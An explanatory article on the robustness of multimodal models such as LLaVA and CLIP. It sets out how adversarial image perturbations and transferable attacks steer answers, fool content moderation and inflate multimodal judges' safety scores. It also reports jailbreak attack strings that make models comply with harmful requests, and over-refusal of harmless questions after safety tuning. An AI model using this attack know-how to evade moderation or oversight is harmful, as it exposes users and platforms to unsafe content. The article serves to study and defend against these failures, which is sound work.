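# Why multimodal models fail on adversarial inputs, unfamiliar layouts and long image sequences, and what can be done about it

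## What is a multimodal model, and when has it failed?

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use such models, through products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, to describe photographs, read charts and documents, and answer questions about pictures. Researchers use "vision-language model", "vision LLM" and "large multimodal model" for much the same thing. Model names change every few months, but the basic design has changed less. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook, describes a vision encoder that turns the image into vectors, a language model that generates the text, and a mechanism that feeds those vectors to the language model.

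### From image to answer

Suppose someone gives LLaVA-1.5 a street photograph and asks, "How many cars are there in the image?" Liu, Li and colleagues presented this open model in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). It is old by now, but its parts are few and easy to follow.

Software first resizes the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into square patches 14 pixels wide. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) established this method. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide gives N = HW/P² patches, where P is the width of a patch in pixels. Here that is 336 × 336 / 14² = 576, or 24 rows of 24.

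Each patch holds 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values each, or 588 numbers. A learned linear map turns these into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the encoder adds a position vector for the patch's place in the sequence. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the position vectors start out with no information about two-dimensional layout. The network has to learn from data that patch 25 lies directly below patch 1.

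The 576 vectors then pass through the 24 layers of the vision encoder. In each layer, every patch vector takes in information from all the others, so the vector for a patch that shows half a wheel can also carry information about the car around it.

The connector, a small two-layer network, then converts the encoder's vectors into visual tokens, which have the same format as the language model's word vectors. In one version, described in *X-LLaVA* (2024), it converts 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each into 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers each.

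The language model receives the visual tokens and the words of the question as one sequence. It computes a probability for every possible next word (strictly, word piece), picks one, appends it and repeats. For an answer made of pieces x₁ to x_L, the probability is

p(answer | image, question) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | image, question, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁).

The number the model generates in "There are three cars" depends on the visual tokens, the question, and the words "There are". The formula doesn't guarantee that the visual tokens determine the number, so a language prior, the tendency to give the usual answer for such words or scenes, can outweigh them.

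This design affects robustness in two ways. First, the language model never receives pixels, so it cannot recover any detail that the encoder dropped. Second, images take up a lot of the sequence. At 576 visual tokens each, twenty images fill 11,520 places before the question begins. Higher resolution also uses more tokens. The 336-pixel encoder was the highest-resolution one that Liu and colleagues could get off the shelf, so they also built a variant of LLaVA-1.5 that cuts a larger image into tiles, encodes each tile separately and adds a shrunken copy of the whole image.

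### How CLIP learns from captions

The vision encoder in LLaVA-1.5 is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They collected 400 million image-text pairs from public sources on the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for text containing any of 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query.

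CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a single vector. A training step takes a batch of N pairs, where N was 32,768. The two networks encode all the images and all the captions, and the program computes the cosine similarity sᵢⱼ of every image i with every caption j. The result is a grid of about 1.07 billion similarities, of which only the 32,768 on the diagonal belong to true pairs. Training pushes those up and the rest down. For the images the loss is

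L_image = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ],

where τ is a learned number that sets how sharply the loss separates near misses. A second term, L_text, does the same with the roles swapped (pick the right image for each caption), and the total loss is the average of the two.

OpenAI's team had first tried to predict each caption's words in order. A simpler system that predicted the words but not their order learned to recognise the object categories of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, three times as fast. Training the simpler system to match images with captions, instead of predicting words, made it another four times as efficient.

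Training CLIP to match images with captions can leave detail out of its image vectors. A vector needs to hold only enough to pick the right caption out of the batch, and a caption such as "cars on a busy street" can be the right match without giving the number of cars or their positions. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP, used as a classifier without further training, was weak at counting objects in synthetic scenes and at judging the distance to the nearest car. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it. Multimodal models also use CLIP differently from how it was trained. The loss acts on one summary vector for the whole image, whereas LLaVA takes the grid of patch vectors.

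### What visual instruction tuning adds

CLIP can match a picture to a caption but cannot write an answer. A language model can write one, but it cannot use CLIP's vectors until it is trained on them. Visual instruction tuning trains it with examples that each contain an image, an instruction and a good response. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and the first LLaVA.

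Such examples were scarce, so they had GPT-4 write them. The version they used accepted only text, so for each photograph they gave it several human captions and a list of objects with the coordinates of the boxes around them. Its answers could be no more faithful to the photograph than those captions and boxes. One set of captions described people loading luggage into a black SUV in an underground car park. GPT-4 wrote a question about the challenges the people faced, and an answer about fitting all the bags into the vehicle. The full set has 158,000 examples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 reasoning questions.

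The first stage of LLaVA's training used 595,000 image-caption pairs to train only the connector, which was a single matrix in this first version. The second stage used the instruction examples to train the connector and the language model together. The vision encoder stayed frozen in both stages. Instruction tuning like this can change how the language model uses the visual tokens, but any remedy that leaves the encoder unchanged is limited to what the encoder extracts.

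Tuning data can also cause errors that look like poor vision. The first LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions because its training examples contained few of them. When Liu and colleagues added VQA-v2, a dataset of short-answer questions about photographs, the score on MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions, rose from 809.6 to 1,197.0 with no change in input resolution or language model size. A wrong answer alone therefore doesn't show which part of the model went wrong.

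### Why so many models share an encoder

OpenAI released CLIP's weights, and reusing them is far cheaper than training a new encoder. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) list this saving among the method's main benefits in their survey of the field, *Visual Instruction Tuning towards General-Purpose Multimodal Model*. As a result, many open models use CLIP's encoder, as shown by the list of twenty that Tu, Cui and colleagues tested in *How Many Unicorns Are in This Image?* (2023).

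| Vision encoder | Model families | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G | MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP, InternLM-X | 9 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L | LLaVA, LLaMA-Adapter, mPLUG-Owl | 7 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-E | CogVLM | 1 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | Qwen-VL-Chat | 1 |
| ImageBind ViT | PandaGPT | 1 |
| No separate encoder | Fuyu | 1 |

Sixteen of the twenty use one of two encoder designs, and eighteen use some relative of CLIP. A relative can also depend on the original CLIP for its training data. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) notes that OpenAI's CLIP was used to filter the two billion image-text pairs in LAION-2B, the collection used to train OpenCLIP. The original is also still in use. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) used LLaVA-1.5 with the 336-pixel CLIP encoder for some of its experiments.

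Twenty models provide much less evidence than twenty independent ones would, because many of them share an encoder. If that encoder has a weakness, many of the models will have it too. Anyone can download the encoder and look for its weaknesses directly.

### When an error is a robustness failure

A robustness failure is an error on a changed input when the model handles a matched, easier input correctly. For example, a model correctly counts three cars in a photograph, but answers five after someone changes the photograph in a way that leaves three cars plainly visible. If LLaVA-1.5 miscounts the cars in a clear, unchanged photograph, it has made an ordinary mistake because it is bad at counting them.

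The change can be deliberate. An attacker starts with an ordinary image and computes a modification that makes the model err, usually within a perturbation budget, which limits how much any one pixel can change. The modified image is called an adversarial example. Attackers can do the same with text.

The input can also have an unfamiliar form, with no attacker involved. A line drawing, a poster made of several panels or an instruction with a hypothetical clause may be rare in the training data. Such inputs are usually called out-of-distribution, but outsiders seldom know exactly what the training data contained, so the label is often an educated guess.

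Long image sequences cause a different kind of failure. A model may be able to describe each of thirty ordinary photographs when shown it alone, but fail to answer a question about one of them when shown all thirty together.

Failure rates from these situations measure different things. The failure rate on a sample of sketches roughly predicts how often a model will fail on similar sketches. The rate on adversarial examples measures how often a search for failures succeeded, so it depends on the searcher's method, persistence and resources. An 80% failure rate under attack doesn't mean that users will get wrong answers 80% of the time.

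### Reading a score

Three figures help interpret a test score. Chance level is what a model would score without looking at the image, by guessing or by repeating the most common answer. A human baseline is what people score on the same questions, and it matters most when the input may be unreadable. A matched control is the model's score on inputs that differ only in the change under study, ideally the same picture and question without that change. Comparing the averages of two separate collections is weaker because the collections may differ in other ways.

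Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. F1, common for yes/no tests, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R). Precision (P) is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall (R) is the share of true "yes" cases that it finds. *CIDEr* (2014) introduced the CIDEr metric, which scores a caption by how well its words and short phrases match a set of human captions for the same image, with less weight on phrases common in captions of many images.

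F1 scores in particular need careful interpretation. On a test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, a program that always prints "yes" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 is 67% even though its accuracy is 50%. CIDEr, whose scores are not percentages, has given high scores to sentences that people judge to be poor. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) therefore adopted a modified version, CIDEr-D, which is harder to game.

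### The 2023 suite of Tu and colleagues

Tu and colleagues tested the same set of models on unfamiliar inputs and deliberate attacks. They built two image-question datasets, each with a variant, and ran attacks on both the image and text sides.

OODCV-VQA, the first dataset, has seven groups of photographs. Six cover unusual poses, shapes, textures, surroundings and weather, and objects partly blocked from view. The seventh contains ordinary photographs. The questions come from templates, with 1,400 of the form "Is there a car in the image?" and 2,844 of the form "How many cars are there in the image?" The main results pool all seven groups instead of using the ordinary photographs as a control.

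Its variant, OODCV-Counterfactual, adds a condition to the question, such as a car leaving the scene or two more arriving. Some conditions change nothing ("after no additional car was added"), so in principle they can be used to test whether the wording alone causes errors.

The answer key has a serious flaw. By the paper's own count, the correct answer is "yes" to every plain yes/no question and "no" to every counterfactual one. A program that always printed "yes" would score 100% on the plain questions and 0% on the counterfactual ones without processing the images. The counting questions are better because their answers range from zero to five, but always answering "zero" would still score 31.6% on the plain set and 25.1% on the variant, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

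The second dataset, Sketchy-VQA, tests whether a model can tell if a named object appears in a hand-drawn sketch. It has 4,000 yes/no questions about 2,000 sketches, 40 for each of 50 objects with common English names, such as "chair" and "dog". The variant, Sketchy-Challenging, uses 50 objects with uncommon names, such as "stapler" and "hourglass". Neither set includes photographs of the same objects. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that sketches can be hard for people too, but report no human baseline.

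One image attack adds noise to 200 photographs so that CLIP's vector for each picture moves towards an unrelated phrase. The attack counts as a success only if the model never mentions the labelled object when asked for a description in four different wordings. The test has good controls, since it also uses the same photographs without noise and with random noise. Another image attack optimises images on three of the models to draw out toxic text, then tries them on the rest. The text attack uses attack strings, which are pieces of text, found by automatic search, that make a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse. It covers 100 harmful requests and compares four LLaVA models with the language models they were built from.

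GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, was tested differently from the twenty open models. Its questions about unusual photographs and sketches were all ones that four InstructBLIP models had answered wrongly, and its 200 attacked images had already fooled four LLaVA models. Human annotators judged its answers. Any model would probably score lower on those questions about photographs and sketches than on the full datasets. GPT-4V's scores are therefore not comparable with those of the open models, even though the paper prints them in the same tables.

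## Why does a small change to an image change the answer?

Suppose someone wants a model that correctly counts three cars in a street photograph to answer five instead. The photograph is 336 by 336 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so they can adjust 338,688 numbers, each between 0 and 255. Under a perturbation budget of 8/255, they can raise or lower each number by at most 8, about 3% of the range. An image altered that little usually looks the same as the original.

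The budget, written ε, is a crude proxy for "too small to notice", because it caps the change to each value separately and doesn't limit the pattern that the changes form together. Budgets range from 8/255 to 64/255 in the work described here, so a success rate means little without the budget used.

### What the attacker computes

Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, write the attack as an optimisation problem. For one image and one question, the attacker chooses a perturbation δ to

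maximise L(F(x + δ, q), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i.

Here x is the image, q the question, y the correct answer and F the model. The loss L is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. This is an untargeted attack, because any wrong answer counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong answer in advance, say "five", and minimises the loss for that answer instead. This is usually harder, because only one of the many possible wrong answers counts as a success.

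An attacker who has the model's weights can make a white-box attack, using the same calculus that trained the model. Training calculates how a tiny change to each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower it. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, calculates how a tiny change to each colour value in the image would affect the loss, and uses gradient ascent to move the values in the direction that raises it. After each small step, the program reduces any change larger than ε to ε, then repeats the calculation on the new image.

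In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the model's weights and so cannot compute its gradients. The attacker can instead send the model many images and learn from its responses. Another option is to compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a different model with public weights, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access, 16 assume white-box access, and the rest are in between or mixed.

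### How tiny changes add up

The simplest example is a linear model, which multiplies each colour value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds the results to get a score, s = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and the average size of a weight is 0.001, changing one value by 8/255 (about 0.031) shifts the score by about 0.00003, which is negligible.

Now change all of them, each in its harmful direction: down where the weight is positive, up where it is negative. Every shift lowers the score, and together they come to

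ε Σᵢ |wᵢ| = (8/255) × 338,688 × 0.001 ≈ 10.6.

If the clean photograph scored 4, the altered one scores −6.6. A model that answers "three" only when the score is above zero would therefore change its answer.

Random noise of the same size has much less effect, because the direction of each change is random and most of the resulting shifts cancel. With every weight at 0.001, the typical net shift is about 0.018, nearly 600 times smaller than when the directions are chosen deliberately. A model can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail on an adversarial perturbation that changes no pixel by more than the noise does.

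Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It explains why small changes can matter, but it is incomplete. Whether a shift of 10.6 is large depends on how much the scores of ordinary images vary. If those scores differ by hundreds, the shift changes few answers. More pixels also don't automatically make a model easier to attack, because training may spread the same total weight over more values.

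Real networks aren't linear, either. In a linear model the harmful direction is the same everywhere, so one step of the maximum allowed size is the best possible attack. In a deep network the direction changes as the image changes, which is why attackers take many small steps (Tu and colleagues took 1,000 per image). The linear account also explains transfer only if we assume that separately trained networks end up with similar weights.

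### Patterns that predict but break easily

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued instead that photographs contain many faint patterns that people don't notice but that do correlate with particular kinds of object. A network trained only for accuracy will use those patterns because they help it get the right answer, but a slight change to the pixels is enough to add or remove one.

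In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", researchers altered training photographs slightly so that a trained classifier put each in a different class, then relabelled each photograph with that class. To a person, the pictures looked plainly mislabelled, such as a dog marked "cat". The researchers trained a new classifier on only these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels, where it did far better than chance. Only the alteration connected the dog picture to the label "cat", so it must have contained something that also helps to recognise real cats.

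This helps explain transfer, because two networks trained on similar photographs will tend to learn some of the same fragile patterns, and a perturbation that adds one of them can mislead both. The experiment used image classifiers, not multimodal models, and it shows that perturbations can carry useful patterns, not that they always do. The linear account may still be right about how small changes accumulate, and the fragile-feature account adds a reason why the harmful directions exist and why different networks share them.

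*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides loosely related evidence from multimodal models. When the researchers amplified a few of their perturbations until they were easy to see, they found recognisable outlines of the objects they wanted the model to report. This suggests that, at least at the 12/255 and 16/255 budgets they used, part of what transfers may simply be a faint picture of the target object.

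### Why attacking CLIP can be enough

In a system like LLaVA, the language model receives the image only as visual tokens, so an attacker who changes the vision encoder's output changes all the information the language model has about the image. The answer may still be fluent and confident but describe a different scene. When the encoder is CLIP, whose weights are public, the attacker can compute its gradients without using the multimodal model built on it.

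This reasoning has a gap, because attacks on CLIP usually steer its summary vector, not the patch vectors that LLaVA uses. The encoder computes its summary from the patches, so a large shift in the summary normally comes with shifts in the patch vectors, but those shifts may not mislead the language model.

It is harder to explain why attacks transfer to models with other encoders. Nie and colleagues used 1,000 images to measure whether differently trained encoders treat the same pictures as similar. One of their CLIP encoders and the encoder of InternVL-3.5, an open multimodal model, were more alike in some late layers than in their final ones. An attack that uses only CLIP's final output may therefore miss some of what the two encoders have in common. Consistent with this, their own attack targets several late layers at once and transfers better than earlier attacks, although it also differs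 from those attacks in other ways.

### The test on 200 photographs

Tu and colleagues computed their perturbations using a single CLIP encoder. The stronger version of their attack pulls each picture's vector towards the words "dog", "spaceship" and "coconut" at once. The table gives the share of the 200 photographs whose labelled object appeared in none of a model's four descriptions.

| Model | Clean | Random noise | Attacked, 32/255 | Attacked, 64/255 |
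|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (Vicuna-7B) | 19.0% | 23.5% | 81.5% | 87.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 24.0% | 21.0% | 38.5% | 60.5% |
| LLaMA-Adapter | 10.0% | 12.5% | 70.0% | 77.0% |
| InternLM-X | 16.5% | 13.0% | 48.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 8.5% | 26.5% | 25.0% | 57.5% |
| Fuyu | 22.5% | 28.5% | 29.0% | 50.5% |
| CogVLM | 11.0% | 11.0% | 13.0% | 35.0% |
| Mean of all 12 open models tested | 16.1% | 19.9% | 48.8% | 64.5% |

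The other eight open models in the suite, from the MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP families, are missing because another attack in the same comparison used those families to build its images.

The first LLaVA model missed 19.0% of the objects in clean images and 87.5% under attack, so the attack added 68.5 percentage points to its miss rate. Some of the clean misses may not be errors of vision, since the test looks for the label and a description can use another word for the same thing.

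The largest budget, 64/255, lets each colour value move by a quarter of the brightness range in either direction, which is well beyond what most people would call a small change. GPT-4V described one attacked photograph, of a chandelier, as low-resolution and heavily pixelated. The 32/255 column is closer to the usual idea of an adversarial example, though it is still four times 8/255.

At a perturbation size of 32/255, the models differed sharply. The first LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter, both built on OpenAI's CLIP, missed most of the objects. LLaVA-1.5 also uses CLIP but did much better, possibly because its version of CLIP takes larger images than the attacked version. The attack did no more damage to Qwen-VL-Chat and Fuyu than random noise did. A perturbation aimed at CLIP may have been little more than ordinary noise to those two models, but how much this result shows depends on the strength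 of the random noise, which is missing from the table.

Tu and colleagues concluded that Fuyu, which has no separate vision encoder, was less vulnerable. Its miss rate at 64/255 was below the average but more than double its rate on clean images, so leaving out the encoder did not make the model immune. Fuyu may share some fragile patterns with CLIP, or a perturbation that strong may degrade the image itself. Testing random noise with the same 64/255 limit could have helped to distinguish these explanations.

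CogVLM held up best, going from 11.0% to 35.0%. Tu and colleagues suggest that its larger visual component protected it, which is plausible but untested. Like CogVLM, InternLM-X uses a relative of CLIP, but it reached 70.0%.

The wrong descriptions didn't always match the three target words. Most of the open models described a person when given an attacked image of a hummingbird. For the attacked chandelier, LLaVA-1.5 did report coconuts, on a tray carried by someone in colourful clothes. The attack was targeted with respect to CLIP, but the results measure only whether it stopped the models from identifying the original object.

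Unlike the open models, GPT-4V often refused to answer. On images that had already fooled four LLaVA models, it gave wrong descriptions for 26% and refused another 22% at a perturbation budget of 32/255. Doubling the budget to 64/255 raised errors only to 30%, but refusals to 48%. With random noise, it was wrong on 4% and refused 8%. A refusal is much better than a confident false description if someone is relying on the answer, but it is still a failure if they needed the picture described.

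### How well do attacks transfer to commercial models?

Newer attacks succeed with smaller changes to the image and under a stricter test. The newest figures, from August 2026, are in a preprint by Jia, Qin and colleagues, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They paired 1,000 source photographs with 1,000 unrelated target photographs and altered each source by at most 16/255, using three CLIP encoders and two other open models as surrogates. The commercial model then described the altered source and the untouched target. GPT-4o scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and an attack counted as a success if the score was at least 0.5, which roughly means that the descriptions share a main subject.

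| Model family | Earlier version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5.5: 69.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 61.4% |
| Claude Opus | Claude Opus 4.8: 82.2% | Claude Opus 5: 75.6% |
| Gemini Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 77.6% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 81.2% |

All of these figures use the same image pairs. The newer GPT and Claude models were somewhat harder to mislead and the newer Gemini model was slightly easier, so there is no sign that ordinary model updates are solving the problem. A separate attack, in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), succeeded 69.2% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% of the time on Claude 4.7.

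The automatic judge rarely counts a success by accident, even with a threshold of 0.5. Two older attacks, scored in the same way, succeeded less than 1% of the time on average against the commercial models in Jia and colleagues' main comparison. A more practical reservation is that the source photographs were only 224 by 224 pixels, much smaller than those people normally upload.

Nie and colleagues report similar figures from a different research group and with a different attack. At 16/255, with only three CLIP encoders as surrogates, the average success rate was 77.1% over ten recent models, some of them open. On six of those models they also varied the budget:

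| Budget | Average success, new attack | Average success, M-Attack (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.7% | 12.2% |
| 12/255 | 67.3% | 29.7% |
| 16/255 | 81.4% | 39.7% |

The results for the two smaller budgets are whole percentages for each model, which suggests that they rest on only about 100 images, but the gap between the attacks is large. M-Attack uses the same three surrogates, so at 8/255 a better search nearly quadrupled the success rate on the same models. A low success rate may therefore only mean that nobody has found a good attack yet.

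Both papers come from the designers of the attacks, and nobody seems to have independently repeated their headline results. As a partial check, both groups ran the same four older attacks on GPT-5.4, and the success rates they measured differed by 4.5 to 8.2 points. For one of the four, an earlier attack by Jia's own group, Nie and colleagues measured 35.0% and Jia and colleagues measured 29.6%. So the basic finding, that perturbations computed on open encoders can steer a commercial model, does not depend on one laboratory.

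The attacks affect question answering as well as image description. Nie and colleagues asked questions about 300 photographs from VQA-v2 and scored the answers with partial credit. The average score over six models fell from 60.7% on the clean images to 16.1% on the attacked ones, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 69.6% to 21.9%. This result is in some ways more convincing than the caption test because the questions have known answers and the clean images act as a matched control.

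The attack also works on content moderation, where a model has to say whether an image contains a given kind of unsafe material. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the unsafe images before the attack and 9.1% after it. Claude Opus 4.8's detection rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. Someone who wants to post a forbidden image has an obvious motive to attack the model, and controls every pixel of the image.

More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5.5 followed the attack on 64% of images with reasoning turned off and on 70% with high reasoning effort. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning can make the error worse. If the test again used about 100 images, the difference is only about six images, which is weak support for that claim. The claim is still consistent with how these models work, because a model that starts reasoning from the wrong visual tokens has no clean copy of the image to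 check against.

### Attacks on multimodal judges

Developers use some multimodal models as judges, to score how well a generated image matches its prompt or how safe it is. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, tested whether a perturbation of at most 8/255 could raise these scores. They measured the change on a scale from 0 to 100, without setting a threshold for success.

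With full access to the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the attack made it rate unsafe images as much safer. The average safety score rose under all five scoring methods, by between 16.8 and 55.4 points, with the largest rise from 27.9 to 83.3. Random noise changed the scores by about 5 points at most. The attack's results were less consistent on LLaVA-1.5, where scores rose by between 1.0 and 24.7 points.

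Perturbations transferred well between closely related models. Those computed on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model raised the image-quality scores given by the 32-billion-parameter version by 3.6 to 11.4 points. They also raised the safety scores given by LLaVA-Reward, a dedicated safety judge trained from a Qwen model, by 26.9 points.

The effect almost disappeared on GPT-5. The quality scores it gave rose by 0.22, 0.70 and 0.02 points under three scoring methods, from starting values of about 80. Wang and colleagues describe this as successfully deceiving the model, but changes that small would hardly matter to anyone using the scores. The attack was probably weaker than the caption attacks partly because its surrogate was a single Qwen model instead of several encoders. The scores also had less room to rise because they were already high. An unsafe image with a low safety score would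 have been a better test of GPT-5.

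## What do attack strings and words printed in images do?

Attack strings can make a multimodal model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and a misleading word in an image can make it name the wrong object. Misleading words take no computation, since someone can write "taxi" on a sticky note and put it next to a clock.

### Four language models and the LLaVA models built from them

Developers usually build a multimodal model from a language model that already refuses harmful requests. Tu and colleagues tested whether visual instruction tuning weakens those refusals by sending their 100 harmful requests to four language models and their LLaVA counterparts. They sent the requests first alone and then with attack strings found separately for each model, and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether the answers were harmful.

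| Original language model | No string: original | No string: LLaVA | With string: original | With string: LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-v0-7B | 2% | 20% | 95% | 98% |
| Vicuna-v1.5-7B | 2% | 6% | 98% | 98% |
| Vicuna-v1.5-13B | 1% | 1% | 94% | 97% |
| LLaMA-Chat-13B | 0% | 0% | 23% | 86% |
| Average | 1.3% | 6.8% | 77.5% | 94.8% |

Tu and colleagues concluded that visual instruction tuning weakens refusals. On average, the tuned models did give more harmful answers, both with and without attack strings, but in each case a single pair of models accounts for most of the increase. Without strings, the Vicuna-v0 pair accounts for 18 of the 22 extra harmful answers, and two pairs show no increase. With strings, the LLaMA-Chat pair accounts for 63 of the 69, and the average increase over the other three pairs is only two points. Those three had almost no room to rise, since the original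 models already complied at least 94% of the time. Mistakes by the automatic judge could also explain differences of three or four answers in 100.

Strings found on the original language models worked almost as well on LLaVA, with average compliance of 75.8%, compared with 77.5% on the original models. Strings found on LLaVA transferred less well, with compliance falling from 94.8% on LLaVA to 49.8% on the original models. In the LLaMA-Chat pair, strings found on the original model worked on 23% of requests to that model and 21% of requests to LLaVA, so LLaVA was no more compliant when given the same strings. But it was much easier to find new strings that worked on LLaVA, and none of those worked on the original. GPT-4V complied with only 2 to 5 of the 100 requests, whichever model the strings came from.

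Images altered to induce toxic output transferred poorly to other models. They made toxic answers 2.1 times as likely on the three models used to create them, but the increase across all the models was only about 5%.

### Does visual instruction tuning really weaken refusals?

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*. They also gave identical text to multimodal models and their underlying language models, but used more questions. One of their tests, XSTest, has 200 harmful questions and 250 harmless ones that sound harmful, such as how to "kill" a Python process.

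Compliance with the harmful questions rose from 9.5% to 26.5% for the smaller LLaVA-1.5, from 5.5% to 10.0% for the larger one, and from 3.0% to 16.5% for MiniGPT-v2. The scoring was crude, because any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as compliance, even a useless one. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 also answered more of the harmless questions (up from 74.0% to 91.2%). Visual instruction tuning seems to have made the models more willing to answer questions in general.

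Harmful training examples explain only part of this. An automatic filter flagged 247 examples in LLaVA-1.5's training data, and retraining the smaller model without them reduced its compliance from 26.5% to 22.5%, still far above the original 9.5%. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) filtered both text and images before training a LLaVA-style model on Llama 2. Its average compliance with harmful text requests across two test sets still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. One set dominates that average, but compliance also rose on the other, SorryBench, from 6.5% to 26.2%.

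So Tu and colleagues' conclusion was probably right for open models of that period, though their own data support it only weakly. The effect can also occur without images. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which fine-tuning a language model on harmless text weakened its refusals.

It is less clear what the models lose. Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, call this loss catastrophic forgetting, meaning that new training overwrites what the model learned earlier, and say that changing more of the model's parameters makes it worse. But Zong and colleagues found that LoRA, a method that trains relatively few parameters, weakened refusals more than full training did, until they removed the flagged examples.

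Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* that the model still recognises harmful requests but has learned to answer whenever it receives an image, because visual instruction data contain almost no refusals. To test this, they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 5,000 ordinary examples and 2,000 harmless medical-image conversations in which they had replaced one answer with a stock refusal. Nothing in these examples distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Yet compliance with one set of harmful image requests fell from 96.4% to 5.6%, while the model answered 90.4% of XSTest's harmless questions, down from 92.0%.

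That would be hard to explain if the model had forgotten which requests are harmful. But the repair was incomplete, as refusals of harmful text questions rose only from 75.5% to 82.0%. After the repair, the model also refused 11.6% of ordinary prompts from one instruction dataset, up from none.

### Do newer models still have this weakness?

In one family of open models, adding an image now does little to reduce refusals of plainly worded harmful requests. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) compares refusals of harmful requests sent as text alone and with seven kinds of image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of the text requests but 76.9% with the kind of image that lowered refusals most. For the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 99.6% and 97.0%. These results don't isolate the effect of visual instruction tuning, because they don't include the language models from before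 that training.

Other tests still find a large gap. In *MMAligner* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL refused about 80% of unsafe text requests but 49.8% of multimodal ones. ChatGPT and Gemini refused 57.0% and 46.9% of the multimodal requests. Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rates differ so much between the two papers that the choice of requests clearly matters a lot.

The form of the requested answer also affects whether models refuse harmful questions. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, asked five models the same harmful questions in two forms, one requesting a written answer and the other a point or box marking something in the image. On 659 questions about direct harm, the average refusal rate was 62.9% for written answers and 19.4% for points and boxes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest gap, refusing 93.6% of requests for written answers and 74.1%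 of those for points and boxes. A model that refuses in words may therefore still mark the object for a robot or another program to act on.

### Can safety examples restore refusals?

Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, a training set of about 3,000 instructions and responses for 2,000 images. The responses include both refusals and helpful answers. They used it to train LLaVA-1.5 in several ways, and the table gives XSTest results for the smaller model.

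| Training | Complied with harmful questions | Answered harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA-1.5 | 26.5% | 91.2% |
| VLGuard mixed into visual instruction tuning | 4.0% | 82.4% |
| VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples afterwards | 6.0% | 80.8% |
| VLGuard alone afterwards | 0.0% | 41.6% |

Mixing in the safety examples worked well, although they made up only 0.3% of the training data. It also made the model refuse about nine more harmless questions in every 100. The content of the examples mattered. When Wang, Guan and colleagues instead mixed in arbitrary refusals equal to 2% or 5% of the original data, the model still complied with about 60% of their harmful image requests.

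Lee and colleagues had less success with VLGuard. Mixing it into visual instruction tuning cut compliance with harmful image requests from 96.2% to 3.1%, but compliance with harmful text requests only fell from 54.4% to 44.8%. Training on VLGuard afterwards reduced both to 0.7%, but refusals of harmless XSTest questions jumped from 19.6% to 73.2%. The original Llama 2 model had refused 68.0% of them, so much of this was a return to its old behaviour. (Zong and colleagues' figures imply a refusal rate of only about 32% for the same language model, so these levels depend heavily on the test set-up.)

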